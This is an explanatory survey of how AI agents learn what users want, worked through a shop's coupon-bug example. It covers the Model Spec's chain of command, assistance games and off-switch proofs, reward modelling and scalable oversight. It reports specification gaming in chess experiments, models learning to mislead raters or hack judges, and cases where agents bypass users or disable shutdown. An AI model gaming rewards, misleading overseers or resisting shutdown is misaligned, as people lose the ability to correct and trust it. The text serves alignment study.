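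Mechergui and Sreedharan give an example with two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one. Suppose the supervisor believes that the left switch is the safe one, but it is actually the right. The agent can't act after reaching either state, so the reward can attach only to pressing a switch. A reward favouring the right switch would work, but the supervisor will accept only one that favours the left, which sends the agent to the unsafe state. They conclude that sometimes no reward function is correct under both the user's model of the task and the system's.

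This result depends on the supervisor rewarding the act of pressing a switch. If the supervisor could reward arrival at the safe state instead, the agent would press the right switch despite the supervisor's confusion. This fits the paper's broader point that expectations carry over from one understanding of the task to the other even when reward functions do not.

If a shop owner tells an agent to change the rounding in the sale-price function, but the fault is somewhere else, following the instruction won't fix the checkout. The instruction "Charge the advertised total" would still state what the owner wants, even if the owner is wrong about the cause. A user who is unsure where a problem lies does better to state the goal and offer any fix as a suggestion.

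Mechergui and Sreedharan object to having users list all their expectations, because the list could be very long and people leave out whatever they believe can't happen, such as a robot jumping onto a table. The owner would not think to write "leave past orders alone" without first imagining that a coupon fix could change them.

### Telling ambiguity from cheating

When an agent does something its user didn't want, it may have misread an unclear instruction or knowingly exploited a loose one. In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues studied this problem by telling language-model agents to win against a chess engine, a program that plays far better than people. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 often hacked the game by default, while the older GPT-4o did so only after the researchers told it that normal play wouldn't work.

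Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated a later chess experiment with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The prompt told the model that the test would evaluate "your ability to play chess", and only a win scored. In all 20 runs, Astra used the Stockfish chess engine to choose its moves and never mentioned the engine in its final output. It won 19 games and drew one. Hoang then linked the words "your own ability" to a short file that defined them as what the model could work out through its own knowledge and reasoning. In five runs with the definition, Astra read the file first, never used the engine and lost every game.

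Hoang also looked for the smallest change that would work, trying 41 versions of the prompt three times each and then testing the five most promising in ten new runs each. Replacing "your ability" with "your own reasoning", with no separate file, reduced engine use to 1 run in 10. The other four linked to files of a few words, and engine use was 0 in 10 for three of them and 3 in 10 for the fourth.

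The wording clearly mattered. If it had made no difference, the chance that the only five runs without the engine would be the five with the definition is about 1 in 53,000. How far engine use fell is much less certain. A model that still used the engine 45% of the time would have a one in twenty chance of not using it in five runs, and a model that used it 26% of the time would have about the same chance of not using it in ten. The search among 41 versions also left room for luck. If every version had left engine use at 30%, about 14 of them would still have gone three tries without it. The fresh runs guard against this, but they cover only one model playing one game.

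Hoang argues that the drop weakens the case that Astra knowingly broke a rule. A model trained to use tools could reasonably count them as part of its ability. But a model that exploits anything the prompt doesn't rule out would also have used the engine in the first test and stopped in the second, because the definition requires it to rely on its own mind. The results therefore fit both explanations. Astra's silence about the engine is slightly suspicious, though a model that thought engines were allowed would have had no special reason to mention it.

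A better test would measure the model's understanding separately from its play. Researchers could give the original prompt to the same model in a fresh conversation and ask whether the evaluator would accept a win obtained with an engine. If the model usually answered no but still used the engine when playing, the prompt's ambiguity would be a poor explanation for its behaviour.

Brendan Long, commenting on Hoang's post, objects that users can't try every phrasing and keep the one that works. They need to know before asking that the agent will do what they intend. Long is right about what users need, and a misreading can harm the shop owner as much as a deliberate exploit. The remedy still depends on the cause, because clearer wording fixes a misreading, but an agent that looks for gaps in its instructions will exploit another.

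### Instructions, acceptance criteria and general rules

Adding acceptance criteria, which are conditions the finished work must meet, can narrow the gaps. The owner might write that a $40 item at 25% off, with a 10% coupon, must cost $27, that a refund must return the amount paid, and that past invoices must not change. Writing the first condition forces the owner to decide whether the two discounts combine. The conditions are also easy to check, but like any tests, they are only a proxy for what the owner wants.

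A list of criteria should also show which ones the agent may sacrifice for others. Zhou, Chen and He (2026), in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*, separate soft preferences from constraints that no gain elsewhere can offset. For the shop, correct refunds are a constraint and tidy code is a preference. Combining them in a weighted sum loses this distinction, because enough tidiness could then offset a few wrong refunds. Zhou and colleagues argue that a system must first identify which objectives apply in a given situation, and that estimating a single score more accurately can't do this.

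No owner will write criteria for everything, so companies that train models also publish general rules that apply across tasks. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a small set of hard rules, mostly prohibitions, that bind everyone. The other rules are defaults, the model's best guess when nobody has stated a preference. Users can change the tone of answers implicitly, but they need an explicit instruction to change a default such as objectivity. For side effects, the Spec lists considerations to weigh, including whether the model can reverse an action and whether the action is proportionate to the goal.

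OpenAI says it writes so much down partly because a model has access only to the current interaction and rarely has full information about the user's situation. It also argues that intelligence alone can't settle what "helpful and safe" means when values conflict, and that rules must be written down before people can debate them. It compares the Spec to a constitution that needs case law, because no text anticipates every case.

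OpenAI revised the Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises the guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the company wants the model to understand what people want instead of following instructions literally, and that it admits its models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

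A model that looks past the user's words risks substituting its own judgement for theirs. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from the revised text in which OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". If a user asks for help with an angry email, the model may point out that they could regret sending it, but it must not treat its own prediction of regret as the user's decision. By the same reasoning, the coding agent may warn the owner that combined discounts will sell some items at a loss, but it shouldn't quietly cap the discount.

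### Whose instructions count

The owner is often not the only one instructing the agent. A company may have built the coding tool on someone else's model and added its own instructions. OpenAI calls such a company a developer, and Anthropic calls it an operator. In February 2025, OpenAI explicitly ranked its own platform rules first, the developer's instructions second and the user's third. Mowshowitz finds this chain of command fundamentally unchanged in the October 2026 version. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the work subject to both.

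Suppose the tool's maker has instructed the agent never to change payment code without a second person's approval, and the coupon bug is in that code. Under the chain of command, the agent should prepare the fix and request approval, even if the owner tells it to go ahead. The revised Spec also bars the agent from getting round such a restriction by delegating the edit to another agent.

Each rule has its own level of authority, so the order doesn't depend only on who wrote the rule. OpenAI wrote the default against abusive language, but a user can normally override it by asking the model to roast them.

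Anthropic's constitution for Claude ranks the parties similarly but less strictly. The version published in January 2026 generally gives Anthropic more trust than operators, and operators more than users. Operators may restrict what Claude does for users but may not turn it against those users. Mowshowitz contrasts the document's emphasis on character and virtue with the Spec's rules of action. Rules make it easier to predict an answer and easier for an outsider to check whether it complied, but character may be a better guide where no rule fits, if training instils it.

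Ranking instructions by who gave them determines which one prevails, but the model must still work out what that instruction means. OpenAI asks models to follow both the letter and the spirit of higher-ranking instructions, which requires interpretation at every level of the ranking.

Written rules can be unclear or inconsistent. To check behaviour against the Spec, OpenAI wrote 596 test prompts on 225 important clauses from all of the Spec's policy sections, an average of fewer than three prompts per clause. Such a test might reveal a clause that models often misread. Contradictions are harder to find, because 225 clauses form 25,200 pairs, and two clauses may conflict only when an unusual request involves both. OpenAI says it also finds ambiguities through public criticism and during development, when reasonable readings of the same text lead to different behaviour.

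Mowshowitz's review criticises OpenAI's revised Spec on these grounds. Under the Spec, the model should treat the side effects of its actions as real, even when the task looks like a simulation. Mowshowitz asks why the rule covers only side effects, since direct effects must count too. The review's main complaint is that in many of the new examples, several considerations already settle the answer, so the examples give little guidance in difficult cases. That is a serious fault by OpenAI's own standard, which calls for examples near the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable answers. Even clear rules help only if the model applies them, and training it to do so is a separate problem.

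### When to ask

An agent that is still unsure can ask the user. The coupon bug has at least two readings. The coupon may reduce the sale price further, or the customer may get only the larger of the two discounts. For the $40 item, the first reading gives a price of $27 and the second gives $30.

Suppose the agent gives the first reading a probability of 0.8 and the second 0.2. A right guess is worth 10 to the owner. A wrong one is worth −20, because customers will pay the wrong amount until somebody notices. Acting at once on the likelier reading is worth

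$$0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times (-20) = 4$$

If the owner's answer settles the matter, asking is worth 10 minus the value lost by asking, including through delay and interruption. Asking is therefore better than guessing if that loss is less than 6, which is the chance of a wrong guess (0.2) multiplied by the difference in value between a right guess and a wrong one (30).

Small changes to the example move the threshold a good deal:

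| Situation | Acting at once | Asking, before its cost | Asking pays below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| A wrong guess is easy to undo and worth only −2 | 7.6 | 10 | 2.4 |
| The owner's answer is wrong one time in ten | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| The agent overrates its likelier reading at 0.95 | 8.5 (as the agent sees it) | 10 | 1.5 (as the agent sees it) |

An agent has much less need to ask questions if its work can be undone. For example, it could make a change on a separate copy of the code and let the owner try it before any customer sees it. An overconfident agent, however, skips questions it should ask. If interrupting the user counts as a loss of 3, it will stay silent even when the true probabilities give the question a value of 6.

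Zhou and colleagues propose that a system should look beyond acting or asking and weigh a direct answer against clarifying, confirming, disclosing uncertainty, escalating to a person and doing nothing, all in the same decision. They offer a framework but no experimental results. According to Mowshowitz's summary, the revised Model Spec gives similar practical advice. When a request is ambiguous, the model should cover the possible readings where it can. It should check when it expects that the user would not endorse the request on reflection, and seek clarification or offer a safer alternative as needed. To cover both readings, the coding agent could add a setting that switches between the two discount rules and tell the owner which one is on.

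Ordinary test-based training gives an agent little reason to learn to ask the user questions. If nobody in the training tasks can answer and the score depends only on the final code, a question uses up a step and never raises the reward. Developers who want agents to ask need training tasks that include a user or a stand-in for one, and a score that reflects both the benefit of a question and the burden it places on the user. If the score ignores that burden, the agent may learn to ask about everything.

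A good question also has to concern something the user might object to. Mechergui and Sreedharan offer a way to narrow the choice of questions when a user wants the system to reach some states and avoid others. If the behaviour the user expected would already pass through a state, the user can't want to avoid that state, so the system doesn't need to ask about it. For example, the agent doesn't need to ask about editing the checkout code, because the owner expects it to do that. It does need to ask about rewriting stored orders, which the owner didn't expect.

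The method requires a model of what the user believes about the task, which the researchers assume is available. Calculating whether to ask the user a question also requires numerical values for right and wrong guesses, which few owners will have set. The agent has to estimate both the model and the values from the user's feedback and behaviour.

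## Learning the objective from feedback and behaviour

Few programmers could write a formula for how much better one coupon fix is than another, but most can compare two fixes and pick the one they prefer. Their choices are evidence of what they want, and so are the scores developers write and the way users work. To turn this evidence into an objective, a system needs a model of how people's wishes affect what they do. Much of the dispute over these methods concerns what happens when that model is wrong.

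### Reward modelling from comparisons

Suppose answers A and B are worth r_A and r_B to a person. The usual formula, known as the Bradley-Terry model, gives the probability that the person chooses A as

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. The probability depends only on the difference, so adding the same number to every reward doesn't change it.

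Developers don't know these rewards. They train the reward model, a neural network, so that the formula assigns high probability to the choices people actually made. The loss for each comparison is

$$L = -\ln P(\text{chosen over rejected})$$

If the network scores fix A at 2 and fix B at 1, the formula gives A a 73% chance of being picked. If the rater picks A, the loss is 0.31, and training widens the gap between the scores with a strength of 0.27 (one minus the probability of the choice made). If the rater picks B, the loss is 1.31, and training narrows the gap with a strength of 0.73. When 73 raters in 100 pick A, these effects cancel out and the gap stays at about 1.

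The network can then score fixes that nobody has compared, though its errors on them are what overoptimisation exploits.

The formula puts all answers on a single scale, so if raters choose A over B 73% of the time, and B over C equally often, it predicts that they will choose A over C about 88% of the time. Suppose they do so only 60% of the time, perhaps because C has a feature that stands out only next to A. With equal numbers of comparisons, the best fit predicts 61%, 61% and 72%, which is wrong for all three pairs. *ARCANE* (Masters, Grześkiewicz and Albrecht, 2026) reports that earlier critiques found realistic preferences systematically violate the formula's assumptions, including transitivity (anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C).

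The formula also treats disagreement as noise. If 60% of shop owners firmly want coupons to apply to sale items and 40% firmly don't, the fitted difference is 0.41, as if every owner had the same slight preference. A system trained on that score would give all of them what the majority wants.

The formula allows for occasional mistakes by raters, mostly when two answers are about equally good, but systematic mistakes cause more trouble. If a code fix handles refunds incorrectly in a way raters can't see, and 90% of them prefer it because its code is neater, the network learns to score it 2.2 points higher than the alternative. More comparisons only make that wrong estimate more precise. The formula also assumes that people compare answers for their own worth, which is false when they judge them as means to an end.

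### Inverse reward design

Developers who write a reward by hand have particular situations in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who wants her robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. Alice never thinks of lava, so her reward doesn't penalise it, and a robot that maximises the reward may drive through lava. The paper proposes that the robot treat the written reward as evidence of what Alice wants, and interpret it in light of the environment she wrote it for.

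Their model of the designer is that she is more likely to write a reward if it leads to behaviour she truly values in the training environment. For a written reward r̃ and a true reward r\*,

$$P(\tilde r \mid r^*) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[\,r^*(\xi)\,]\big)$$

where ξ is what a robot maximising r̃ would do in training, and β is now a measure of how good the designer is at choosing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this around to give a probability for each possible true reward. Alice's training environment had no lava, so her reward is equally good evidence for a true reward that penalises lava and for one that doesn't. The robot ends up as unsure about lava as it was at the start.

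Being unsure of the true reward isn't enough to change what a system does. Suppose the coding agent's training tasks contained no customer records, and the true reward for altering one could be −10, 0 or +10, with equal probability. An agent that maximises expected reward would be indifferent to altering records, because the average is 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had their robot sample possible true rewards and plan for the worst of them, which in this example would mean leaving the records alone.

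They tested the method on grid maps. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of each test map was lava. In the simplest version, the robot could identify each kind of terrain and reliably avoided the lava. In a harder version, it received 50 numbers for each square, with no lava indicator. It still avoided lava when Alice's reward used those numbers directly. All the methods did much worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label lava as the target.

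The method also helped against a simple kind of reward hacking. Two sensors gave matching readings for every square in training, but one of them gave the target's reading for lava. A robot that took its reward function literally could head for the lava, while the cautious robot went to the square that both sensors identified as the target.

A robot that plans for the worst also avoids good surprises, such as a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest using the robot's uncertainty to decide what to ask the designer. Their model doesn't account for designers with consistent biases, and it can't recover a true reward that is nothing like any the robot considers.

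A designer can supply more evidence by writing several rewards. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate reward for each training environment, and the system infers one true reward that would explain them all. A developer could write one score for a shop with complicated refunds and another for a shop with complicated invoices, without finding a formula that suits both. The inference assumes that each written reward depends only on the true reward and its own environment, so the system would treat a mistake repeated in every environment as several independent pieces of evidence.

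### Assistance games

An assistance game lets a system keep learning what its user wants while they work together. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines it as a two-player game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward. The reward depends on parameters, θ, that only the human knows. If the human wants coffee, the robot receives reward when the human gets coffee, not when the robot gets coffee itself.

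Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning also infers a reward by watching people, but it assumes they act as efficiently as they would alone, which is often a poor way to teach. In the paper's example, a human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.49, so that staples are worth slightly more, and the robot initially considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely.

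| Human makes | Worth | Robot then makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

Making two staples would be the better choice for somebody working alone, but it would lead the robot to overestimate how much the human prefers staples. By making a mixed pair instead, the human gives up 0.02 but shows that the preference is weak, and gains about 4 as a result. This works only if the robot understands why the human chose the mixed pair, because a robot that takes the choice for a mistake won't learn that the preference is weak.

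Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that finding the best pair of strategies reduces to a planning problem for a single decision-maker, in which the robot needs to track only the current situation and its beliefs about θ. The result assumes that both players agree on their strategies before the human learns θ, which few users and assistants will have done.

### The off-switch case

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses an assistance game to examine when a robot would let a human turn it off. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to allow or stop it. Switching off has a payoff of 0.

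Suppose the coding agent wants to release a change that is worth 10 to the user with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. These are the same odds and values as in the coupon question, so releasing it at once is again worth 4. A user who knows which case applies will allow the good change and stop the bad one, so deferring is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. (Asking about the coupon rule was worth 10, because the owner's answer revealed the right alternative. A veto only stops the action.)

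If the user makes the wrong decision with probability e in either case, deferring is worth

$$0.8(1-e)\times 10 + 0.2e \times (-20) = 8 - 12e$$

which is more than 4 only while e is below one third. The threshold falls quickly as the agent becomes more confident:

| Agent's probability that the change is good | Acting | Deferring | Deferring is better while e is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 8 − 12e | 33% |
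| 0.95 | 8.5 | 9.5 − 10.5e | 9.5% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1e | 2% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always decides correctly, the robot never loses by deferring, and it strictly gains if it thinks the action could turn out good or bad. A robot that is certain of the action's value has reason to defer only to a human who never errs.

They also consider a human who errs less often when more is at stake. The probability that this human allows an action worth U is 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means more errors. This is the Bradley-Terry formula applied to the choice between the action and switching off. In the example above, with a β of 10, the user allows the good change 73% of the time and the bad one 12% of the time, so deferring is worth about 5.4. With a β of 20, deferring is worth about 3.9, and the agent does slightly better by acting.

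An agent that knows nothing about what the user wants is useless, so making it as unsure as possible would not solve the problem. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Uncertainty beyond that level reduced the value, and the loss grew with the number of actions the robot could choose from.

### When the model of the human is wrong

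All of these calculations use the agent's own beliefs. Suppose the agent thinks the change has a 99% chance of being good when the true chance is 80%, and the user errs 5% of the time. The agent calculates that acting is worth 9.7 and deferring 9.4, so it bypasses the user. At the true probability, acting is worth 4 and deferring 7.4.

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) objects that assistance games do not reliably make a system accept shutdown. A system that learns values follows a shutdown command because the command is informative about which actions are good. Carey constructs cases in which a programmer's error in the set of possible rewards removes that incentive, so the safeguard fails exactly when people would need it. Carey would prefer obedience to depend on less, such as one small module that engineers have verified, rather than on the system being right about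 everything it believes about human values.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that when the human and the agent know different things, the agent may gain by disabling its off switch, even if the human reasons perfectly. Suppose the user can see only that a change touches the payment code, and most such changes do harm, so the user sensibly stops them all. An agent whose private tests show that this particular change is safe does better, by the user's own standards, if it doesn't wait. *Human Control* (2023) proves that an agent in an assistance game does respect shutdown under a list of conditions that few deployed agents would meet. These include knowing everything the human has observed and never receiving an unnecessary shutdown request.

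One reply is that an assistant shouldn't always defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) similarly defines the problem relative to the circumstances, because the desirable shutdown behaviour may differ between them. Not deferring is reasonable with a toddler, but an agent with a mistaken model may treat a competent shop owner the same way.

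Other defenders want systems to be less certain about what users want. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human is not fully rational, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about the human's preferences. It concludes that developers shouldn't build such systems on models that ignore uncertainty. But uncertainty is not sufficient, because in the example, an agent that correctly gives the change an 80% chance of being good will still bypass a user who errs 40% of the time.

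In the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024) recommends keeping a distribution over possible rewards instead of a single best guess. A system that has seen people approve of a little persuasion would then remain unsure whether they want a lot of it. Dragan concedes that this does not help when feedback is systematically biased, because the system will still infer the wrong reward.

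In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) leave the agent's original policy unchanged and train a separate layer that chooses whether to act or ask. This reduced safety violations in tool-use tasks where two 30-billion-parameter language models served as the agent and the overseer.

These replies narrow Carey's objection without removing it. A better-calibrated agent will make fewer wrong decisions about when to defer, but its deference still depends on its beliefs. An approval step that the agent has no permission to change would protect the shop even if those beliefs were wrong.

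### AssistanceZero

Until recently, researchers could solve assistance games only for toy problems, with fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one in the video game Minecraft with more than 10^400 possible goals. A human builds a house from a blueprint that the assistant can't see. The assistant watches and helps, and both earn a point for each correct block placed or removed and lose one for each mistake.

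A standard reinforcement learning algorithm failed at this. At first, most of the assistant's guesses were wrong and lost it points, so it learned to build little or nothing. Even with adjustments, it built only about 7% of the house.

AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. Its network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the human will do next. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, a system that plays Go and chess, uses those predictions to simulate possible futures and choose an action. The network then learns to imitate the search's choices. In tests with a simulated human, the assistant built 27% of the house and cut the human's actions from 200 to 158. After training, it did just as well without the search, so extra computation during use doesn't explain the gain.

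The choice of simulated human also mattered. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people over 18 building sessions and compared several models of human builders. Models trained only to earn reward finished about 97% of a house in five minutes, whereas real people finished 42%. A model that imitated the recordings predicted individual actions well but finished only 17%, because its small errors accumulated. Adding planning to the imitation model raised this to 44%, and they trained their final assistant with the combined model.

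The study then compared AssistanceZero with two other assistants. One resembled code-completion tools and acted only when it was confident of the human's next move, and the other imitated an expert human helper. In simulation, each of these built about 2% or 3% of the house, while AssistanceZero built 26%. Real participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitation-trained assistant's at 1.7 and an expert human's at 4.0. Participants also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. When a participant removed one or two misplaced blocks, AssistanceZero often removed the others.

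Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare their assistant with full reinforcement learning from human feedback, which they thought would be hard to apply in this setting. A more basic limit is that the simulator had the blueprint during training and could score every block exactly. The experiment therefore shows that an assistant can infer an unstated goal from a known family of goals, but not how to train one when nobody can write down the correct score.

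In their plan for language models, a language model would play the user, and the reward for a coding assistant would come from tests hidden from that user. The assistant would then have a reason to look for bugs the user hadn't noticed and to ask questions when the task was unclear. But hidden tests are still a proxy, with the same gaps as other tests.

Theoretical work has clarified what efficient algorithms can achieve. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) gives an exact solution for assistance games in which a single step can settle the robot's uncertainty. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a human and an assistant who learn separately over many rounds. With their algorithms, the average reward eventually reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have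 earned. They prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which most theorists doubt, though particular games may well allow more. The assistant in this model sees the true reward after every round, whereas a coding agent usually sees only whether the user seems satisfied.

### Feedback after the outcome

People can judge a result better once they have seen its consequences. In Dragan's example, a user asks an assistant to book a table at a full restaurant, and the assistant hacks the booking system to put the user's name on somebody else's reservation. The user sees a reservation and gives a thumbs up, but would not have done so if they had known about the hack.

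With hindsight feedback, raters wait until more of the outcome is visible, or see a simulation of what would follow. Suppose some coupon fixes contain a refund fault that 30% of shop owners notice within a month. If owners rate fixes on the first day, good and faulty fixes both get full marks. If they rate them a month later and give zero when they have noticed a fault, the faulty fixes average 0.7 of full marks, so training rewards good fixes more on average.

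Waiting to see the consequences delays feedback, and by then the owner may not know which of several changes caused the problem. A simulation is faster, but its usefulness depends on how accurate its predictions are. Neither method helps if the consequences stay hidden, as when the user never learns about the stolen reservation. An agent that can influence what its user sees later might also learn to conceal faults for longer. In another of Dragan's examples, the assistant persuades the user to want a different restaurant, and the user may still be satisfied with that choice a month later.

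### Rubrics

A reward model's score doesn't show what earned it. A rubric divides the score into criteria that a user can read and change. In the system that Masters and colleagues built, a language model called the manager asks the user a few questions and writes a list of criteria with weights that add up to 1. Each criterion has a checker, either a short program or another model, that returns a number between 0 and 1. The total score is

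$$\hat u = \sum_j w_j v_j$$

where w_j is the weight of criterion j and v_j is the checker's result. A second model, the worker, receives the rubric as instructions, and the system can also use it to choose among several finished outputs.

Masters and colleagues first trained the manager to imitate example conversations and rubrics. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for rubrics that led to better work and penalise it for burdensome questions and expensive checks. They used 219 professional tasks, such as preparing spreadsheets and reports, and kept 44 for testing. The scores below are averages on those 44 tasks, graded using rubrics written by experts.

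| Source of the rubric | One output | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Manager after imitation only | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Manager after reinforcement learning | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Expert | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The manager gained nothing from choosing among the eight outputs without a rubric. The learned rubrics helped much more with choosing an output than with producing one. The improvement from reinforcement learning was also uneven. With eight outputs, the fully trained manager beat the version trained only by imitation on 22 tasks and lost on 19, although the difference in average scores was statistically significant.

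The experts' rubrics were the true standard throughout, and a simulated user answered the manager's questions. The results therefore show that the manager could largely recover an existing rubric, but not that it would satisfy a user whose wishes no rubric captured. Masters and colleagues also warn that the manager could learn criteria that correlate with good work but don't contribute to it.

A rubric is also a weighted sum, so good work elsewhere can offset broken refunds. If correct refunds have a weight of 0.2, a fix that breaks refunds but is otherwise perfect scores 0.8. A fix that handles refunds correctly and scores 0.7 on everything else gets only 0.76.

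### A family of proxies

In *Alignment via Generalization*, published in October 2026, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give each requirement a threshold instead. They represent the user's intention by a large family of proxies, each with its own way of measuring loss, its own set of situations and a maximum acceptable loss. The aim is to minimise the probability that the system fails a proxy drawn at random from the family:

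$$P\big(\text{expected loss on the proxy} > \text{its threshold}\big)$$

Once the code is readable enough, making it more readable doesn't raise the score, so it can't make up for broken refunds. Rare situations can also have their own proxy, so that they count even if they seldom occur in ordinary work.

The developers train on some of the proxies and hold back the rest. Passing the unseen ones is evidence that the system learned more than the checks used in training. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua calculate how much testing this takes. Suppose losses run from 0 to 1, and developers want to catch any agent that misses the threshold by more than 0.1 on over 5% of the family. They would draw 120 new proxies and test the agent on 35 new examples of each, or 4,200 in all. An agent that bad would pass every check at most 5% of the time. The calculation holds only if developers finish the agent before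 drawing the proxies. If they use the results to improve the agent, they can't rely on the calculation when they retest it on the same proxies.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose a training procedure called proxy-boosting. The developers train a model on a weighted mixture of the proxies, measure which ones it falls short on, give those more weight and train again. The final system picks one of the resulting models at random for each task. They prove that this system meets every training requirement on average, provided that some single model could meet them all by a margin and each round of training comes close enough to the best possible result.

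Those conditions are strong, and the guarantee may take many rounds of training. With 100 proxies, a net margin of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 24,000 rounds, though fewer might be enough in practice. Individual models in the mixture may also fail some requirements, and a shop owner's task could go to one of those models.

The paper contains no experiments and leaves open how many training proxies a system needs before success carries over to unseen ones. The guarantees cover only the family of proxies that developers have chosen. If none of the proxies involves refunds, passing all of them gives no assurance that refunds work. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest using an AI agent to propose missing requirements, but note that it may share the blind spots of the system it tests.

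## Judging work the user cannot check unaided

Learning from feedback requires raters who can tell good work from bad, because training rewards whatever looks right to the rater. The shop's owner can see that the checkout now charges $27, but not that refunds on the same order will come out wrong. A programmer could find that fault, but may have only ten minutes to review a change that would take a day to check properly.

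### Approval without correctness

Suppose a coding agent's fixes are correct 60% of the time, and raters approve all the correct fixes and a quarter of the wrong ones. The agent's approval rate is then 70%. It can reach 90% either by correcting two thirds of its wrong fixes or, without correcting any, by presenting them more convincingly so that raters approve three quarters of them. Both changes earn the same reward, and the second may be much easier to learn.

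In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave participants three to ten minutes to judge a language model's answers to reading questions or its solutions to programming problems. After reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model was better at convincing participants that its answers were correct, but no better at the tasks. The false positive rate, or how often participants accepted wrong answers, rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programming problems.

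That result is now in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the study's code and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and very easy to exploit. When they fixed these problems in one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claims. They do not dispute that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, but it is less clear how far ordinary training leads models to act on it.

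The effect is easier to demonstrate when a language model does the rating. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models to solve school mathematics problems. A separate model, the judge, was given each problem and solution but no answer key, and the reward was its confidence that the answer was right. With one judge of 3 billion parameters, the share of the smaller model's test answers that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91% in 150 training steps, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. Across 12 pairings of model and judge, average accuracy never rose by more than 4 percentage points. One accepted solution was correct until its last step, which gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31 instead of 41.

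Wang also trained the same models with the answer key as the reward. The larger one, with 1.5 billion parameters, gained 5.4 points, so the judge had caused its earlier lack of progress. The smaller one made no detectable gain even with the key, possibly because the training was short.

### Ways to extend a judge's reach

Researchers working on "scalable oversight" look for ways a weaker judge, human or machine, can reliably supervise a stronger system. Most proposals use AI to help with the judging.

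In iterated amplification, which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed in 2018, a person splits a question they can't answer into easier ones. To decide whether the coupon fix is safe to release, for example, a reviewer might ask which functions read the discounted price, and whether each still bases refunds on the amount the customer paid. Copies of the current model answer these smaller questions, and the reviewer combines the answers. Developers then train the model to produce the combined answer directly. Copies of the improved model answer the smaller questions in the next round, so the reviewer can take on harder problems.

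Guan and Hou (2026) object in *When Debate Fails* that amplification relies on people to split tasks into parts, which may not work for tasks beyond human ability. Errors can also accumulate. If an answer depends on ten parts and each is independently right 97% of the time, all ten are right only 74% of the time.

Recursive reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues proposed in the same year, extends people's evaluations instead of their answers. Developers first train a helper on a task that people can judge, such as writing tests for refunds. People then use the helper to evaluate something harder, such as a whole coupon fix, and their judgements train the next reward model. Guan and Hou point out that the first level still needs reliable labels, and that its errors may carry into later levels.

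A simpler kind of help is a critic, a model that looks for flaws in another model's work. Even if the owner cannot review the code, they can act on a critique such as "buy a sale item with a coupon, return it, and compare the two amounts". *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that earlier studies found that model-written critiques help people find flaws in summaries and code, although critics also invent problems. Larger models were better critics, but their own work was harder to criticise.

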